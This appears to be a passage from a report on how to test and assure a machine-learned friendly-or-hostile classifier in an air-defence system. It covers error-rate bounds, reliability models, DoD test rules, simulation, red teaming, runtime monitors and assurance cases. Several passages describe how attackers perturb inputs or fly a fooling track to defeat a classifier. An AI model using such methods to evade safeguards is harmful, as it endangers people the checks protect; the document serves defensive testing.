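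Simulators can also provide evidence by producing millions of labelled tracks, but only to the extent that the classifier makes the same errors on simulated tracks as on real ones. Mathematical analysis can sometimes prove that no small change to a given input will change the label the classifier gives it. Dong and colleagues note that such proofs usually cover smaller regions of the input space than their own method has to assess.

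Changing the design may help more than any of these. The separate circuit, for example, blocks a launch at any aircraft giving a valid friendly signal. If it stopped 999 of every 1,000 mistaken engagements, the limit on the classifier's error rate would rise a thousandfold, to 2.5 in 10,000. Testers could demonstrate that with 12,000 error-free tracks, plus about 3,000 successful trials of the circuit. But the circuit has to be that reliable on the tracks the classifier gets wrong. It would not have protected the British Tornado, whose transponder was faulty.

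### Counting independent trials

The rule of three is based on the number of independent trials, and a set of radar recordings usually contains far fewer of these than its size suggests. A classifier that relabels a track every few seconds produces hundreds of labels for one aircraft. If it recognises the aircraft in one radar return, it will probably do so in the next, so the second correct label adds very little evidence.

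Suppose a contractor reports 12 million correct labels and no errors, from 20,000 tracks with 600 labels each. The limit applies to whole tracks, so the test contains at most 20,000 trials, even though the 12 million labels appear to meet the requirement.

Even those tracks may not be independent. If they come from 400 training flights, with 50 tracks from each, then tracks from the same flight share an aircraft, a crew, the weather and the state of the radar. Statisticians describe the similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if tracks from the same flight are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the classifier gets either all or none of a flight's tracks right. With *n* tracks in groups of *m*, the *effective sample size* is roughly:

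*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

At a correlation of 0.1, the 20,000 tracks are worth 20,000 / 5.9, or about 3,400 independent ones.

| Correlation within a flight | Effective sample size | False-hostile rate supported | Expected friendly losses at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 3,400 | 1 in 1,100 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 400 | 1 in 130 | 30 |

Testers can't tell from an error-free test which row applies, because they estimate the correlation from how errors cluster. They have to take a value from earlier versions or similar systems, or use the bottom row and count each flight as one trial. More flights are generally better than more tracks from the same flights.

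Clustering also occurs in field data. A September 2026 review, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie), analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. The monthly counts for Cruise and Zoox varied about as much as they would if the events were independent. The variance was twice that level for Waymo and three times that level for Pony AI. A doubled variance means that the data contain roughly half as much information as they seem to.

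### When the test tracks differ from those in service

The bound also assumes that the test tracks follow the operational profile. Suppose testers obtain 12 million independent tracks and the classifier labels all of them correctly, but only 1 track in 1,000 is a low-flying helicopter. The test then includes 12,000 helicopter tracks, enough to support an upper bound of 1 in 4,000 on the error rate for helicopters. If the battery is later stationed beside a helicopter base and 5% of its friendly tracks are helicopters, it will meet 2,500 of them. If the error rate equals that bound, and the figures for the operator and the interceptor stay the same, the expected losses are 2,500 / 4,000 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.05, which is 50 times the limit for all aircraft together.

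Nobody knows the future profile exactly, so an assessor could calculate the bound for several plausible profiles and report the worst result. This requires a separate count of test tracks for each type of aircraft.

An enemy can deliberately change the profile of tracks the classifier sees. The bound limits the error rate on tracks that turn up at random, but an attacker can search for a rare track that fools the classifier and then fly it repeatedly. A classifier that errs once in 4 million ordinary tracks might misclassify that track every time. More random testing is an inefficient way to find such a track.

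### The Liverpool reliability model

Dong and colleagues, led from the University of Liverpool, try to get more from limited data by also testing the classifier on small variations of each recorded input. The research arm of Britain's Ministry of Defence, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, supported the work, and two of its staff are co-authors.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) raised three objections to ordinary accuracy tests in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, an earlier version of the paper. They wrote that test sets rarely represent the operational profile, cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and don't show how the classifier responds to slight changes in its input. The second objection is the least convincing, because if testers draw tracks at random from the operational profile, the confidence bound depends on how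 many they draw, not on how many are possible.

The model estimates λ, the probability that the classifier mislabels a random input in use. It has four steps:

1. Engineers divide all possible inputs into small cells. Each cell has to be small enough that everything in it has the same true label. To choose the size, they measure how close together two recorded inputs with different labels can be.
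2. They estimate what share of real inputs will fall into each cell. The usual technique, kernel density estimation, spreads each recorded input into a small hump and adds the humps together, so cells near many recorded inputs get a high share.
3. They estimate the error rate in each cell by running the classifier on random inputs from it. A cell's true label comes from the recorded inputs inside it. If there are none, the engineers use the label that the classifier itself gives most often. If a cell contains recorded inputs with different labels, they assume that the classifier is always wrong there.
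4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of real inputs and add up the results. They also combine the uncertainties from the second and third steps to get an upper bound on λ.

With *Op* for a cell's share of inputs, the estimate is:

λ = *Op*₁λ₁ + *Op*₂λ₂ + … + *Op*ₘλₘ

If 95% of friendly tracks fell in cells with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and 5% in cells with a rate of 1 in 50, λ would be 0.000095 + 0.001, or about 1 in 900, and most of the errors would come from the 5%.

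Dong and colleagues first tried the model on artificial data, in which a classifier sorted points on a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate was 0.30% with all cells weighted equally and 0.49% with cells weighted by the operational profile. The second rate was higher because the classifier made most of its errors in the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

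This does not work directly for images, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of numbers in the input, and a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608. The team used a neural network to compress each image, to as few as 8 numbers, and estimated the operational profile from those. They then tested only a random sample of small regions around the images they had.

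They applied this version to two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each, they compared an ordinary classifier with one that developers had trained on images altered to fool it (*adversarial training*).

| Images and training | Error rate on ordinary test images | Model's estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
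| Digits, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The model reverses the ranking of the two photograph classifiers by test errors. The ordinary one makes about half as many errors on the test images but performs badly when the model adds small random changes to them. Which classifier is safer depends on whether real images vary in the same way as the model's random changes, and the experiment does not show whether they do.

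For the ordinary digit classifier, the estimate is about one-fiftieth of the measured error rate. Dong and colleagues found that the weights for the digits were very uneven, so the common cells dominate the estimate. An assessor should be wary of this because the weights are also estimates, and if they are wrong, the model could make a poor classifier look safe.

The team also tested the model on two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that recognised six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Adversarial training lowered its detection score from 0.92 to 0.85 out of 1 but improved its estimated reliability. The second was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its overall score from 0.99 to 0.80, and its score for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can cancel out the benefit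 of the training. They plot the robots' estimated error rates but do not give the figures.

Another case was a medical tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The model's estimate for this tool matched the result of 100,000 plain random samples. This is a useful check of the calculation, but the tool is a decision tree with only 11 inputs, much simpler than an image classifier.

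Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the model, including that the recorded data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, that the classifier does better than chance in every cell, and that errors in the cell estimates are independent. They concede that the first assumption may not hold in practice and that independence is hard to justify. The model also covers only the label that an object gets when it first appears. This keeps the trials independent, but it leaves out errors in locating and tracking the object.

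For air defence, the most doubtful assumption is that inputs with different true labels are always some distance apart. This is reasonable for photographs of cats and lorries, but if an ally and an enemy fly the same model of jet, their radar returns can be identical, and no cell is small enough to separate them. The engineers could add other inputs, such as an identification signal, but the problem would remain for a friendly jet with a broken transponder.

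### Reliability growth curves

The methods described so far assess one version of a classifier. A reliability growth curve shows how the failure rate changes as developers find and fix problems. Engineers plot the rate against the number of fixes or the amount of testing, fit a line to the points, and extend the line to predict when the rate will be low enough.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six conventional programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.00077 after the sixth. The fitted line implied that each fix divided the failure rate by about four. At that rate, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the reliability required of flight software, and finding the last bug alone would take 340,000 years. These estimates were probably optimistic, because each of the last three fixes had cut the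 failure rate by less than half.

A growth curve for the air-defence classifier would run into the same difficulty. To get from 1 error in 1,000 tracks to 2.5 in 10 million, developers would have to halve the rate twelve times. Once the rate reached 1 in a million, a test of 100,000 tracks would have a 90% chance of showing no errors. The later points on the curve, which matter most for the safety claim, would then be little more than guesses.

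Retraining also differs from correcting one line of a program, because it can change any of the classifier's weights and introduce errors on tracks that the classifier used to get right. The wheeled robot became much worse at recognising one-way signs after training that was meant to make it more robust. Pan and colleagues recommend that engineers treat each retraining as a repair and check its effect.

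The Department of Defense's September 2025 test guidebook recommends growth curves for autonomous systems. It suggests plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then using the trend to estimate when a system will perform well enough. It warns that engineers may choose an unsuitable growth model, estimate its parameters badly or violate its assumptions, and that most growth models don't account for changes in the environment. For example, if later tests of a classifier included fewer helicopters, its error rate could fall without any improvement in the classifier. The guidebook gives no worked example and refers readers elsewhere for general guidance on reliability growth.

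Pan and colleagues calculated event rates from the self-driving data for December 2017 to November 2019 by dividing each company's monthly events by the miles its cars had driven. Waymo had the most events, 224, but the lowest rate, at 0.083 per 1,000 miles. Zoox had 58 events but the highest rate, at 0.593 per 1,000 miles.

Pan and colleagues then estimated how quickly each rate was changing. Cruise's fell by about 7% a month and Pony AI's by about 14%, while Zoox's stayed flat. Waymo's appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but after they allowed for the clustering of events, they could no longer distinguish this from no change. For Waymo, they advised continuing to monitor the rate and not reporting progress.

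The events in these data are exits from autonomous mode, not crashes, and Pan and colleagues caution that the data miss dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over. A weapons programme could have a similar problem if it plotted operator vetoes as classifier errors. The curve would improve whether the classifier made fewer errors or the operators noticed fewer of them.

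## Verifying the system across conditions and after each update

A classifier with a low overall error rate can still be dangerous in a particular combination of conditions. Suppose the air-defence classifier mislabels 5% of friendly helicopters that fly low through heavy rain, and 1 in 20,000 of all other friendly tracks. If those helicopters make up 1 in 1,000 friendly tracks, the average error rate is about 1 in 10,000, and about half the errors involve those helicopters. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen friendly tracks would have only a 14% chance of including at least one of the helicopter errors.

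Test engineers use *coverage* to mean the range of conditions in which they have tested a system. (This is separate from the structural coverage of a program's code.) Learned components need broad coverage because training usually minimises the average error, and it can lower that average by improving common cases at the expense of rare ones. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives this as a reason why current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It calls for engineers to verify performance separately in each scenario.

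### How many combinations there are

If ten factors affect the classifier, such as aircraft type, altitude, rain, jamming and radar mode, and engineers divide each into five levels, there are 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Supporting an error rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free tracks, so testing every combination to this standard would take about 29 billion tracks.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests needed by covering every combination of levels for any two or three factors, instead of for all ten. Each test sets a level for all ten factors, so it covers 45 pairs of levels.

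| What the tests must include | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every level of each factor | 50 | 5 |
| Every pair of levels from two factors | 1,125 | 25 |
| Every triple from three factors | 15,000 | 125 |
| Every set of four from four factors | 131,250 | 625 |
| Every combination of all ten | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

With ten factors, the pairs do not fit together perfectly, so a real list of tests that covers every pair might have around 50 entries instead of 25.

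The saving depends on the assumption that failures involve only a few factors. The classifier might fail only when four factors coincide, such as a low helicopter, heavy rain, jamming and another aircraft nearby. Those factors have 625 combinations, and a list of 50 tests includes at most 8% of them.

The method also suits ordinary software better than classifiers. A bug in a program usually appears every time the conditions that trigger it occur, so one run can be enough to find it. A classifier may label one low helicopter correctly and mislabel the next, so testers need many tracks for each entry on the list. At 3,000 tracks for each of the 50 entries, the test takes 150,000, far fewer than 29 billion. However, the tracks for any one pair come from only one or two settings of the other eight factors.

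An assessor also can't use the overall error rate from a combinatorial test in a risk calculation, because the list gives rare conditions about as much weight as common ones. Such tests are good for finding combinations of conditions that cause errors. To estimate how often the classifier will err in service, the assessor still needs tracks that follow the operational profile, or a separate error rate for each condition that can be weighted by how often the condition occurs.

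In its September 2025 test guidebook, the Department of Defense says that an autonomous system may meet "billions to trillions of combinations" of conditions and scenarios. It gives no calculation, but thirteen factors with five levels each would produce more than a billion combinations, and eighteen would produce nearly four trillion. For weather alone, the guidebook lists factors including temperature, humidity, cloud, wind, visibility and the angle of the sun.

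The guidebook's main advice is to alternate between cheap tests and accurate ones. Testers first run large batches of simulations on a single component, such as the target detector and its camera. They use the results to rule out conditions in which the component clearly succeeds or fails, and save expensive live trials for the conditions in between. If a live trial contradicts the simulation, they correct the simulation and run the batch again. They then add more components and repeat the cycle until they are testing the whole system.

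Using simulations to choose the conditions for live trials saves effort only if the simulations correctly identify which conditions are easy. If the simulator makes rain look harmless, the testers will leave heavy rain out of the live trials and never discover the mistake. They could guard against this by also running live trials in a random sample of the conditions that the simulator rates as easy.

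The Department of Defense's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025), adds that to avoid costly rework, it is critical to test how people work with the system and whether their trust in it matches its abilities.

### What Manual 5000.101 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational and live-fire testing, whereas guidebooks are optional. In operational testing, government testers try a system in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is.

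The manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both evaluate the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth set, the independent test set, to themselves. It must share no examples with the other sets and must contain both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. For the air-defence classifier, it might include an allied drone that is absent from the training recordings.

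The manual requires testing the model inside the complete system, while testing it by itself is optional. Testers must examine how the model interacts with other components and its operators, what its errors cause, and whether compression has changed its behaviour. A full-system test could catch faults such as the outdated label in the launch queue.

Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI, including poisoned data, inputs designed to fool the model, and attempts to extract information by querying it. Once the system is in service, testers must support monitoring that promptly detects drift (a gradual change in the incoming data). They must also support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance deteriorates.

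The manual does not set a sample size or a maximum error rate. It names accuracy, precision and recall as metrics and leaves programmes to derive any others they need. An assessor may have to ask for the false-hostile rate separately.

The manual is also limited in scope. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a reward), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover missile guidance trained by reinforcement learning or a battle-management aid built on a language model, though Directive 3000.09 would still require verification and validation of the missile. Although it excludes generative AI, the manual tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines in terms of generated content.

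The exclusion still seems to be in force. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official list of manuals, showed 5000.101 with its original date and no change number, and no later revision appears to be public. An assessor should also check that the required tests took place, since NPR reports that, according to officials, Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

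### Simulation

A simulator for the air-defence system would generate aircraft, terrain, weather and jamming, turn them into radar tracks and feed the tracks to the classifier. Testers would know the true identity of every aircraft because the simulator created it, which removes one of the main difficulties of using real recordings. They can also simulate situations too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner flying through a missile attack.

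Later tests can replace parts of the simulation with real components. The Department of Defense recommends running the system's actual software, then running it on the processor it will use in service, and eventually exposing a real vehicle or battery to simulated threats. According to its guidebook, fast simulations can cover trillions of scenarios. At a tenth of a second each, a trillion scenarios would take 10,000 processors nearly four months.

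But if simulated helicopters produce cleaner radar returns than real ones, the classifier will look better than it is. The National Academies call the mismatch between simulated training data and real data "sim-to-real shift". Testers check for such differences by comparing simulated results with live ones. The guidebook advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the averages, and to treat simulation as a complement to live testing.

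The comparison works well for common errors. If the simulator predicts that the classifier will mislabel 1 in 100 low-flying helicopters, a live trial with 500 flights should produce about five errors. Fifteen errors would show that the simulator underestimates the error rate. But if the simulator predicts an error rate of 2.5 in 10 million, the same trial would most likely produce no errors even if the true rate were a thousand times higher. Testers would need millions of live tracks to confirm the prediction, and with that many they could measure the error rate directly.

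Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. When the classifier misclassifies a simulated track, testers can try to reproduce the failure with a real aircraft. If it makes no errors in simulation, how much that result shows depends on how accurate the simulator is. Few public measurements compare the simulated and live performance of weapons, so an assessor will usually have to ask the programme for its own comparison, broken down by condition.

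### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that software has a certain property for every input in a defined set. For example, a toy classifier might calculate a score of 0.6*a* − 0.4*b*, where *a* is an aircraft's speed and *b* is the strength of its friendly signal, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It labels a track hostile if the score is above 0.5. For any track with *a* between 0.5 and 0.7 and *b* between 0.2 and 0.4, the highest possible score is 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.34. This proves that the classifier will never label such a track hostile, which testing individual tracks could not do.

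These ranges tend to become too wide to be useful as they pass through the many layers of a real network. A simple range calculation assumes the worst case at each step, even when the worst cases can't occur together. For instance, if *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives anything from −1 to 1. More exact methods avoid this problem, but their computing time can grow very quickly with the size of the network. The National Academies found that methods for certifying robustness to attack cover only highly restricted kinds of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks.

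It is also hard to state what to prove. Nobody can write a mathematical condition that separates the radar returns of all friendly helicopters from those of all enemy ones, which is why developers used training data. Engineers can instead prove that the classifier gives the same label to a recorded track and every slight variation of it, but this doesn't prove that the label is correct.

The method is more useful for the conventional code around the classifier. In *model checking*, a tool examines every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. Engineers could use it to prove that the launch queue never keeps a hostile label after the classifier has corrected it to friendly. The proof covers only the model, so they would still have to show that the model matches the code.

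### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testers try to make the system fail. In an automated attack, a program starts with a track the classifier labels correctly, calculates which small change would raise the hostile score most, makes that change and repeats until the label switches. Human red teams look for other weaknesses, such as a flight path that makes a missile resemble an airliner.

Researchers measure resistance to such attacks by *robust accuracy*, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly after an attacker alters them within set limits. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not achieved much above 70% on RobustBench, a well-established benchmark for image classifiers. Even the best of these classifiers can therefore mislabel more than a quarter of the images under attack.

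That figure doesn't transfer directly to air defence. RobustBench attackers can change the image itself, whereas an enemy pilot can change the radar data only by manoeuvring, jamming or altering the aircraft. But unlike them, the pilot doesn't have to keep the changes small. A programme would need to measure robust accuracy on radar tracks, using only changes that an aircraft could physically produce.

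A successful red-team attack proves that the system has a weakness, but failed attacks do not prove that it has none, because the testers' methods and time are limited. The Department of Defense also cautions that testers' assumptions about an enemy may not match real threats. An assessor should therefore ask how long the red team worked and whether it could see the model's weights, since seeing them lets an attacker calculate the most effective change to an input and makes an attack much easier.

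Similar techniques can reveal shortcuts that the model learned from its training data. The National Academies describe a system that was meant to distinguish bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They propose changing irrelevant details to see whether the output changes. If every hostile aircraft in the training exercises had approached from the east, the air-defence classifier might have learned to treat that direction as a sign of hostility. Testers could check by rotating recorded friendly tracks so that they appear to come from the east.

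### Runtime assurance

In *runtime assurance*, a simple monitor watches the learned component during operation and overrides it when it is about to do something unsafe. Engineers write the monitor as conventional code, which they can review and perhaps formally verify. The circuit that blocks launches at aircraft with a valid friendly signal is one example. Another monitor might block launches into a corridor reserved for airliners, or switch the battery to manual approval when jamming exceeds the level used in the tests.

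Such a monitor can guarantee that the system obeys a rule however badly the classifier performs, provided that the rule depends on things the monitor can measure reliably. For a corridor, the monitor only has to measure the target's position. But "never fire at a friendly aircraft" is not a usable rule, because the monitor would have to identify friendly aircraft, which is the problem the classifier was built to solve.

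Engineers could have the monitor intervene when an input looks unfamiliar, but detecting unfamiliar inputs is error-prone. The National Academies explain that deep-learning models learn only the features they need for their training task. If a new type of aircraft differs in some other feature, the model may represent it exactly like a familiar one and fail to flag it. The Academies also point out that a machine-learning detector for unsuitable operating conditions will make errors too.

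The monitor also needs a safe fallback. A delivery robot can stop, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile through. Suppose the monitor wrongly blocks 3% of engagements with real missiles. In an attack by twenty missiles, it would have a 46% chance of blocking at least one engagement if the errors were independent. The assessor should report this loss of effectiveness alongside the improvement in safety.

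In its guidebook, the Department of Defense says programmes with a validated monitor can be certified on weaker evidence. This is reasonable for the hazards the monitor covers, but not for others. For example, a monitor that keeps missiles out of the airliner corridor does not justify accepting weaker evidence about the risk to helicopters elsewhere. The Department also acknowledges that defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time is a significant challenge.

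### What remains valid after retraining

If the classifier passes its test on 12 million friendly tracks and developers then retrain it with 5,000 new helicopter recordings, the result is effectively a new classifier with no test record. The Department of Defense warns testers in Manual 5000.101 that even retraining on the same data can produce a different model.

The recorded tracks are still useful because the new version can process all 12 million in two weeks. If it makes no errors, the same bound applies to it as to the old version, as long as developers did not use those tracks for retraining or to choose between versions. If they trained 20 versions that each only just failed to meet the limit, each would have about a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one would pass is 64% if their results are independent. The reserved tracks therefore become weaker evidence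 each time developers learn how a version performed on them, so testers need to keep adding new ones.

A *regression test* checks whether an update has broken something that used to work. Testers run both versions on the same tracks and compare the labels one by one, because a lower error total can include new errors. Suppose the old classifier made 20 errors on 100,000 friendly tracks and the new one makes 15. The update may have corrected 12 errors and introduced 7. If all 7 involve the same model of air ambulance, that aircraft is now much less safe, even though the average has improved. A programme should decide before the test which new errors would stop the release.

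Live trials and trials with crews can't be replayed so cheaply. *Change-impact analysis* helps engineers decide which to repeat. They list what has changed, trace everything that depends on it, and repeat the tests whose results the change could affect. For the air-defence system, the analysis might look like this:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
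| New layout for the operator's screen | Trials of how often crews catch errors | Classifier error rates |
| Higher threshold for a hostile label | Both error rates, recalculated from stored scores, and crew trials if the number of alerts changes | Tests of the radar and launcher |
| Radar software update | Classifier tests on new recordings, and checks of the simulator | Proofs about the launch queue |
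| Retrained classifier | All classifier tests, including attacks, and any monitor settings based on its scores | Tests of a monitor that does not use the classifier |
| Move to a new region, with no software change | The operational profile and the error rate that results from it | Error rates for each type of aircraft in conditions already tested |

With conventional software, engineers can often trace a change to a few functions and retest only those. They can't do this inside a retrained neural network, because training it on new helicopter recordings might also change how it labels jets. They can still save some retesting on the parts of the system around the network, and they save the most when those parts don't depend on its internal workings.

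The last row of the table shows that evidence can go out of date even if nobody changes the software. Watching for errors is a poor way to detect this. If the false-hostile rate rose tenfold, from 2.5 in 10 million to 2.5 in 1 million, one battery would still average only 0.125 errors over its service life. Engineers have to watch the inputs instead, for example by comparing each month's mix of speeds, altitudes and signal strengths with the test data. This comparison would not reveal a concept shift, such as an ally starting to fly the same jet as the enemy.

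Returning to an earlier version, as the manual suggests, can undo a bad update. It is less likely to help when the environment has changed, because the earlier version was trained on even older data.

### Shortages of ranges, targets and models

Many of these tests require facilities that the US military lacks. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, lists the shortfalls in *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report for fiscal 2025. That year, it cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

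Shortages of aircraft, airspace and realistic targets directly affect the testing of systems like the one in the example. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft to play the enemy in tests of how well air-defence sensors track and identify targets, so it must borrow them from the other services. Test ranges also have too little airspace for modern long-range weapons, and the military needs more realistic stand-ins for enemy jets, helicopters and missiles. Without them, testers can't get the live tracks they need to cover important conditions or to check a simulator.

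Testers also lack some of the simulations they need. DOT&E reports that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the military can develop validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated for use in operational tests. Funding for a simulation of the whole missile-defence system ended in fiscal 2024, though DOT&E still sees a need for one. It also wants a credible synthetic range where testers can evaluate the software and hardware of autonomous systems.

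The only cost given in the chapter has little to do with AI. Congress provided $530 million in fiscal 2025 towards replacing two ships that collect data during missile tests. The money covers one new ship, part of the cost of its radar, and part of the cost of the second ship. The replacements should be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031. DOT&E does not estimate the cost of testing a learned component properly, so readers can't tell from the chapter whether such testing is affordable.

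### Would more testing delay weapons that troops need?

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that programmes stop building their own. It also calls for contracts to require developers to disclose where a system uses AI techniques that make it harder to assure, because testers may otherwise not know about this "hidden AI". It further recommends placing operators with developers early, turning principles such as "equitability" into measurable requirements, and adapting test-safety rules for uncrewed systems, whose failures endanger fewer people during trials.

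The National Academies propose changing how engineers develop the component itself. Engineers would start with a catalogue of operating scenarios, set an accuracy target for each, and collect enough training data to meet it. A separate verification team would write its own data requirements and gather its own data. This would address the hidden bad combination much more directly than CNAS's proposals, most of which concern contracts, tools and communication. But no catalogue can include every situation a weapon will meet. The National Academies concede that some of the approach's assumptions, such as that the training data vary in all the ways that matter, can't be checked before the system is in use.

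Both sets of proposals would add work to programmes that are already slow. The Pentagon expected its major weapon programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), and programme officials often blame delays on problems that emerge in testing. Troops can also die if a delay leaves them without a system that would have protected them. In November 2025, the defense secretary ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its test requirements.

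According to GAO, testing usually reveals a delay that began much earlier, when a programme made unrealistic assumptions about how well its system would perform. Cancelling the test would leave the defect for troops to discover. But GAO also found that testing late in development does little to speed up delivery, and it recommends involving testers from the start and testing in short cycles. Its evidence comes from weapon programmes in general, so it doesn't show how much time these changes would save for a learned component.

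The most urgent testing of the air-defence classifier is also the quickest. Developers could connect the classifier to working radars in peacetime, with no control over the launcher, and record its labels. Nearly every aircraft tracked would be friendly or civilian, so almost any hostile label would be an error. If each battery recorded 50,000 friendly tracks over 20 years, 200 batteries would record about 1,400 a day. At that rate, developers would probably detect an error rate of 1 in 1,000 within days. Collecting 12 million tracks would take 24 years, which is too long to delay fielding. A programme could field the system sooner, require human approval for each launch, and keep recording.

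## Making the case that the remaining risk is acceptable

A programme that fields the air-defence system before testing it on 12 million friendly tracks has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in many safety-critical industries would write an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. (When it concerns only safety, they usually call it a safety case.) Writing one should show which evidence is missing, though it cannot replace that evidence.

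### Claims, evidence and doubts

An assurance case begins with a claim, for example that the battery is acceptably unlikely to shoot down a friendly aircraft while defending a particular base. The argument divides this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test result. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram. The diagram also records the context and assumptions, since a claim that is true at one base may be false at another.

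Reviewers then look for doubts that could defeat the argument, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. A doubt may concern the claim, the evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. If the classifier mislabelled a friendly helicopter in last month's exercise, a claim that it never does so is false. If some of the test tracks came from flights used to train the classifier, the evidence is unsound. And if the tracks are sound but all come from clear days, they are weak evidence of how the classifier performs in rain.

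### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building such a case for a machine-learned component. It has six stages, each with a template argument that engineers fill in. Their worked example is a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs.

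The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will pass over that distance to get an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the engineers convert this probability into requirements per frame. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

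Developers can't train or test a model directly against "within 1.2 metres", so the engineers translate the requirements again. The model must reach a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed signs, false detections and how well the predicted box fits the real one.

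Either translation can lose important information. At 30 frames a second, a false-sign rate of 1% per frame would produce a false sign about every three seconds, so the requirement is safe only if the car's other software ignores isolated detections. A model could also reach a combined score of 0.90 if it rarely misses a sign but often detects signs that aren't there. Paterson and colleagues tell engineers to show that the chosen score satisfies all the original requirements, but they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question.

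For the air-defence classifier, the stages might look like this:

| AMLAS stage | What the engineers would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Turn the hazard (the battery engages a friendly track) and the target of 0.001 expected losses into a limit of 2.5 errors in 10 million tracks |
| 2. Requirements | State the limit as a false-hostile rate at the threshold used in service, and list the altitudes, weather and jamming in which it must hold |
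| 3. Data | Show that the tracks come from the right kind of radar, include enough low-flying helicopters and have correct labels |
| 4. Learning | Record why they chose this model and threshold, and test the candidates |
| 5. Verification | Have other people test the model on tracks the developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests on the battery's own processor, and monitor whether the assumptions still hold |

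For the verification stage, Paterson and colleagues recommend testing with realistic cases that are likely to cause trouble, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Like combinatorial testing, this is a good way to find failures but does not give an error rate for the risk calculation.

Published applications of AMLAS include a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, an emergency brake for cars and a wildfire alert. Deploying a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had missed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue on its map. For the defence sector, Paterson and colleagues report only that AMLAS has supported policy and industry guidance. AMLAS also concentrates on supervised learning, so it would need adapting for missile guidance trained by trial and error.

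### A case built on 3,000 tracks

Suppose the only direct evidence for the air-defence system is a test on 3,000 independent friendly tracks without an error. The programme claims that the system's expected friendly losses over its service life are no more than 0.001. A short version of its case, with a reviewer's findings, might read:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mislabels at most 2.5 friendly tracks in 10 million | 3,000 tracks without an error | **Fails.** The test supports a limit of 1 in 1,000, which is 4,000 times too high |
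| The test tracks resemble those in service | The engineers' judgement | **Unsupported.** Nobody has recorded tracks at the base |
| Operators miss at most 10% of the errors | An assumption | **Unsupported.** No crew has taken part in a trial |
| The installed classifier behaves like the tested one | Version records | **Incomplete.** Compression may have changed some labels |
| Other causes add almost nothing to the risk | A hazard analysis | **Incomplete.** The analysis lists swapped labels but gives no rate for them |

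The main claim would follow if all five supporting claims were true, but the first failure is enough to defeat the argument. The programme could honestly claim only that expected losses are no more than four aircraft, and even that depends on the operators' veto. If the veto never worked, the figure would be 40.

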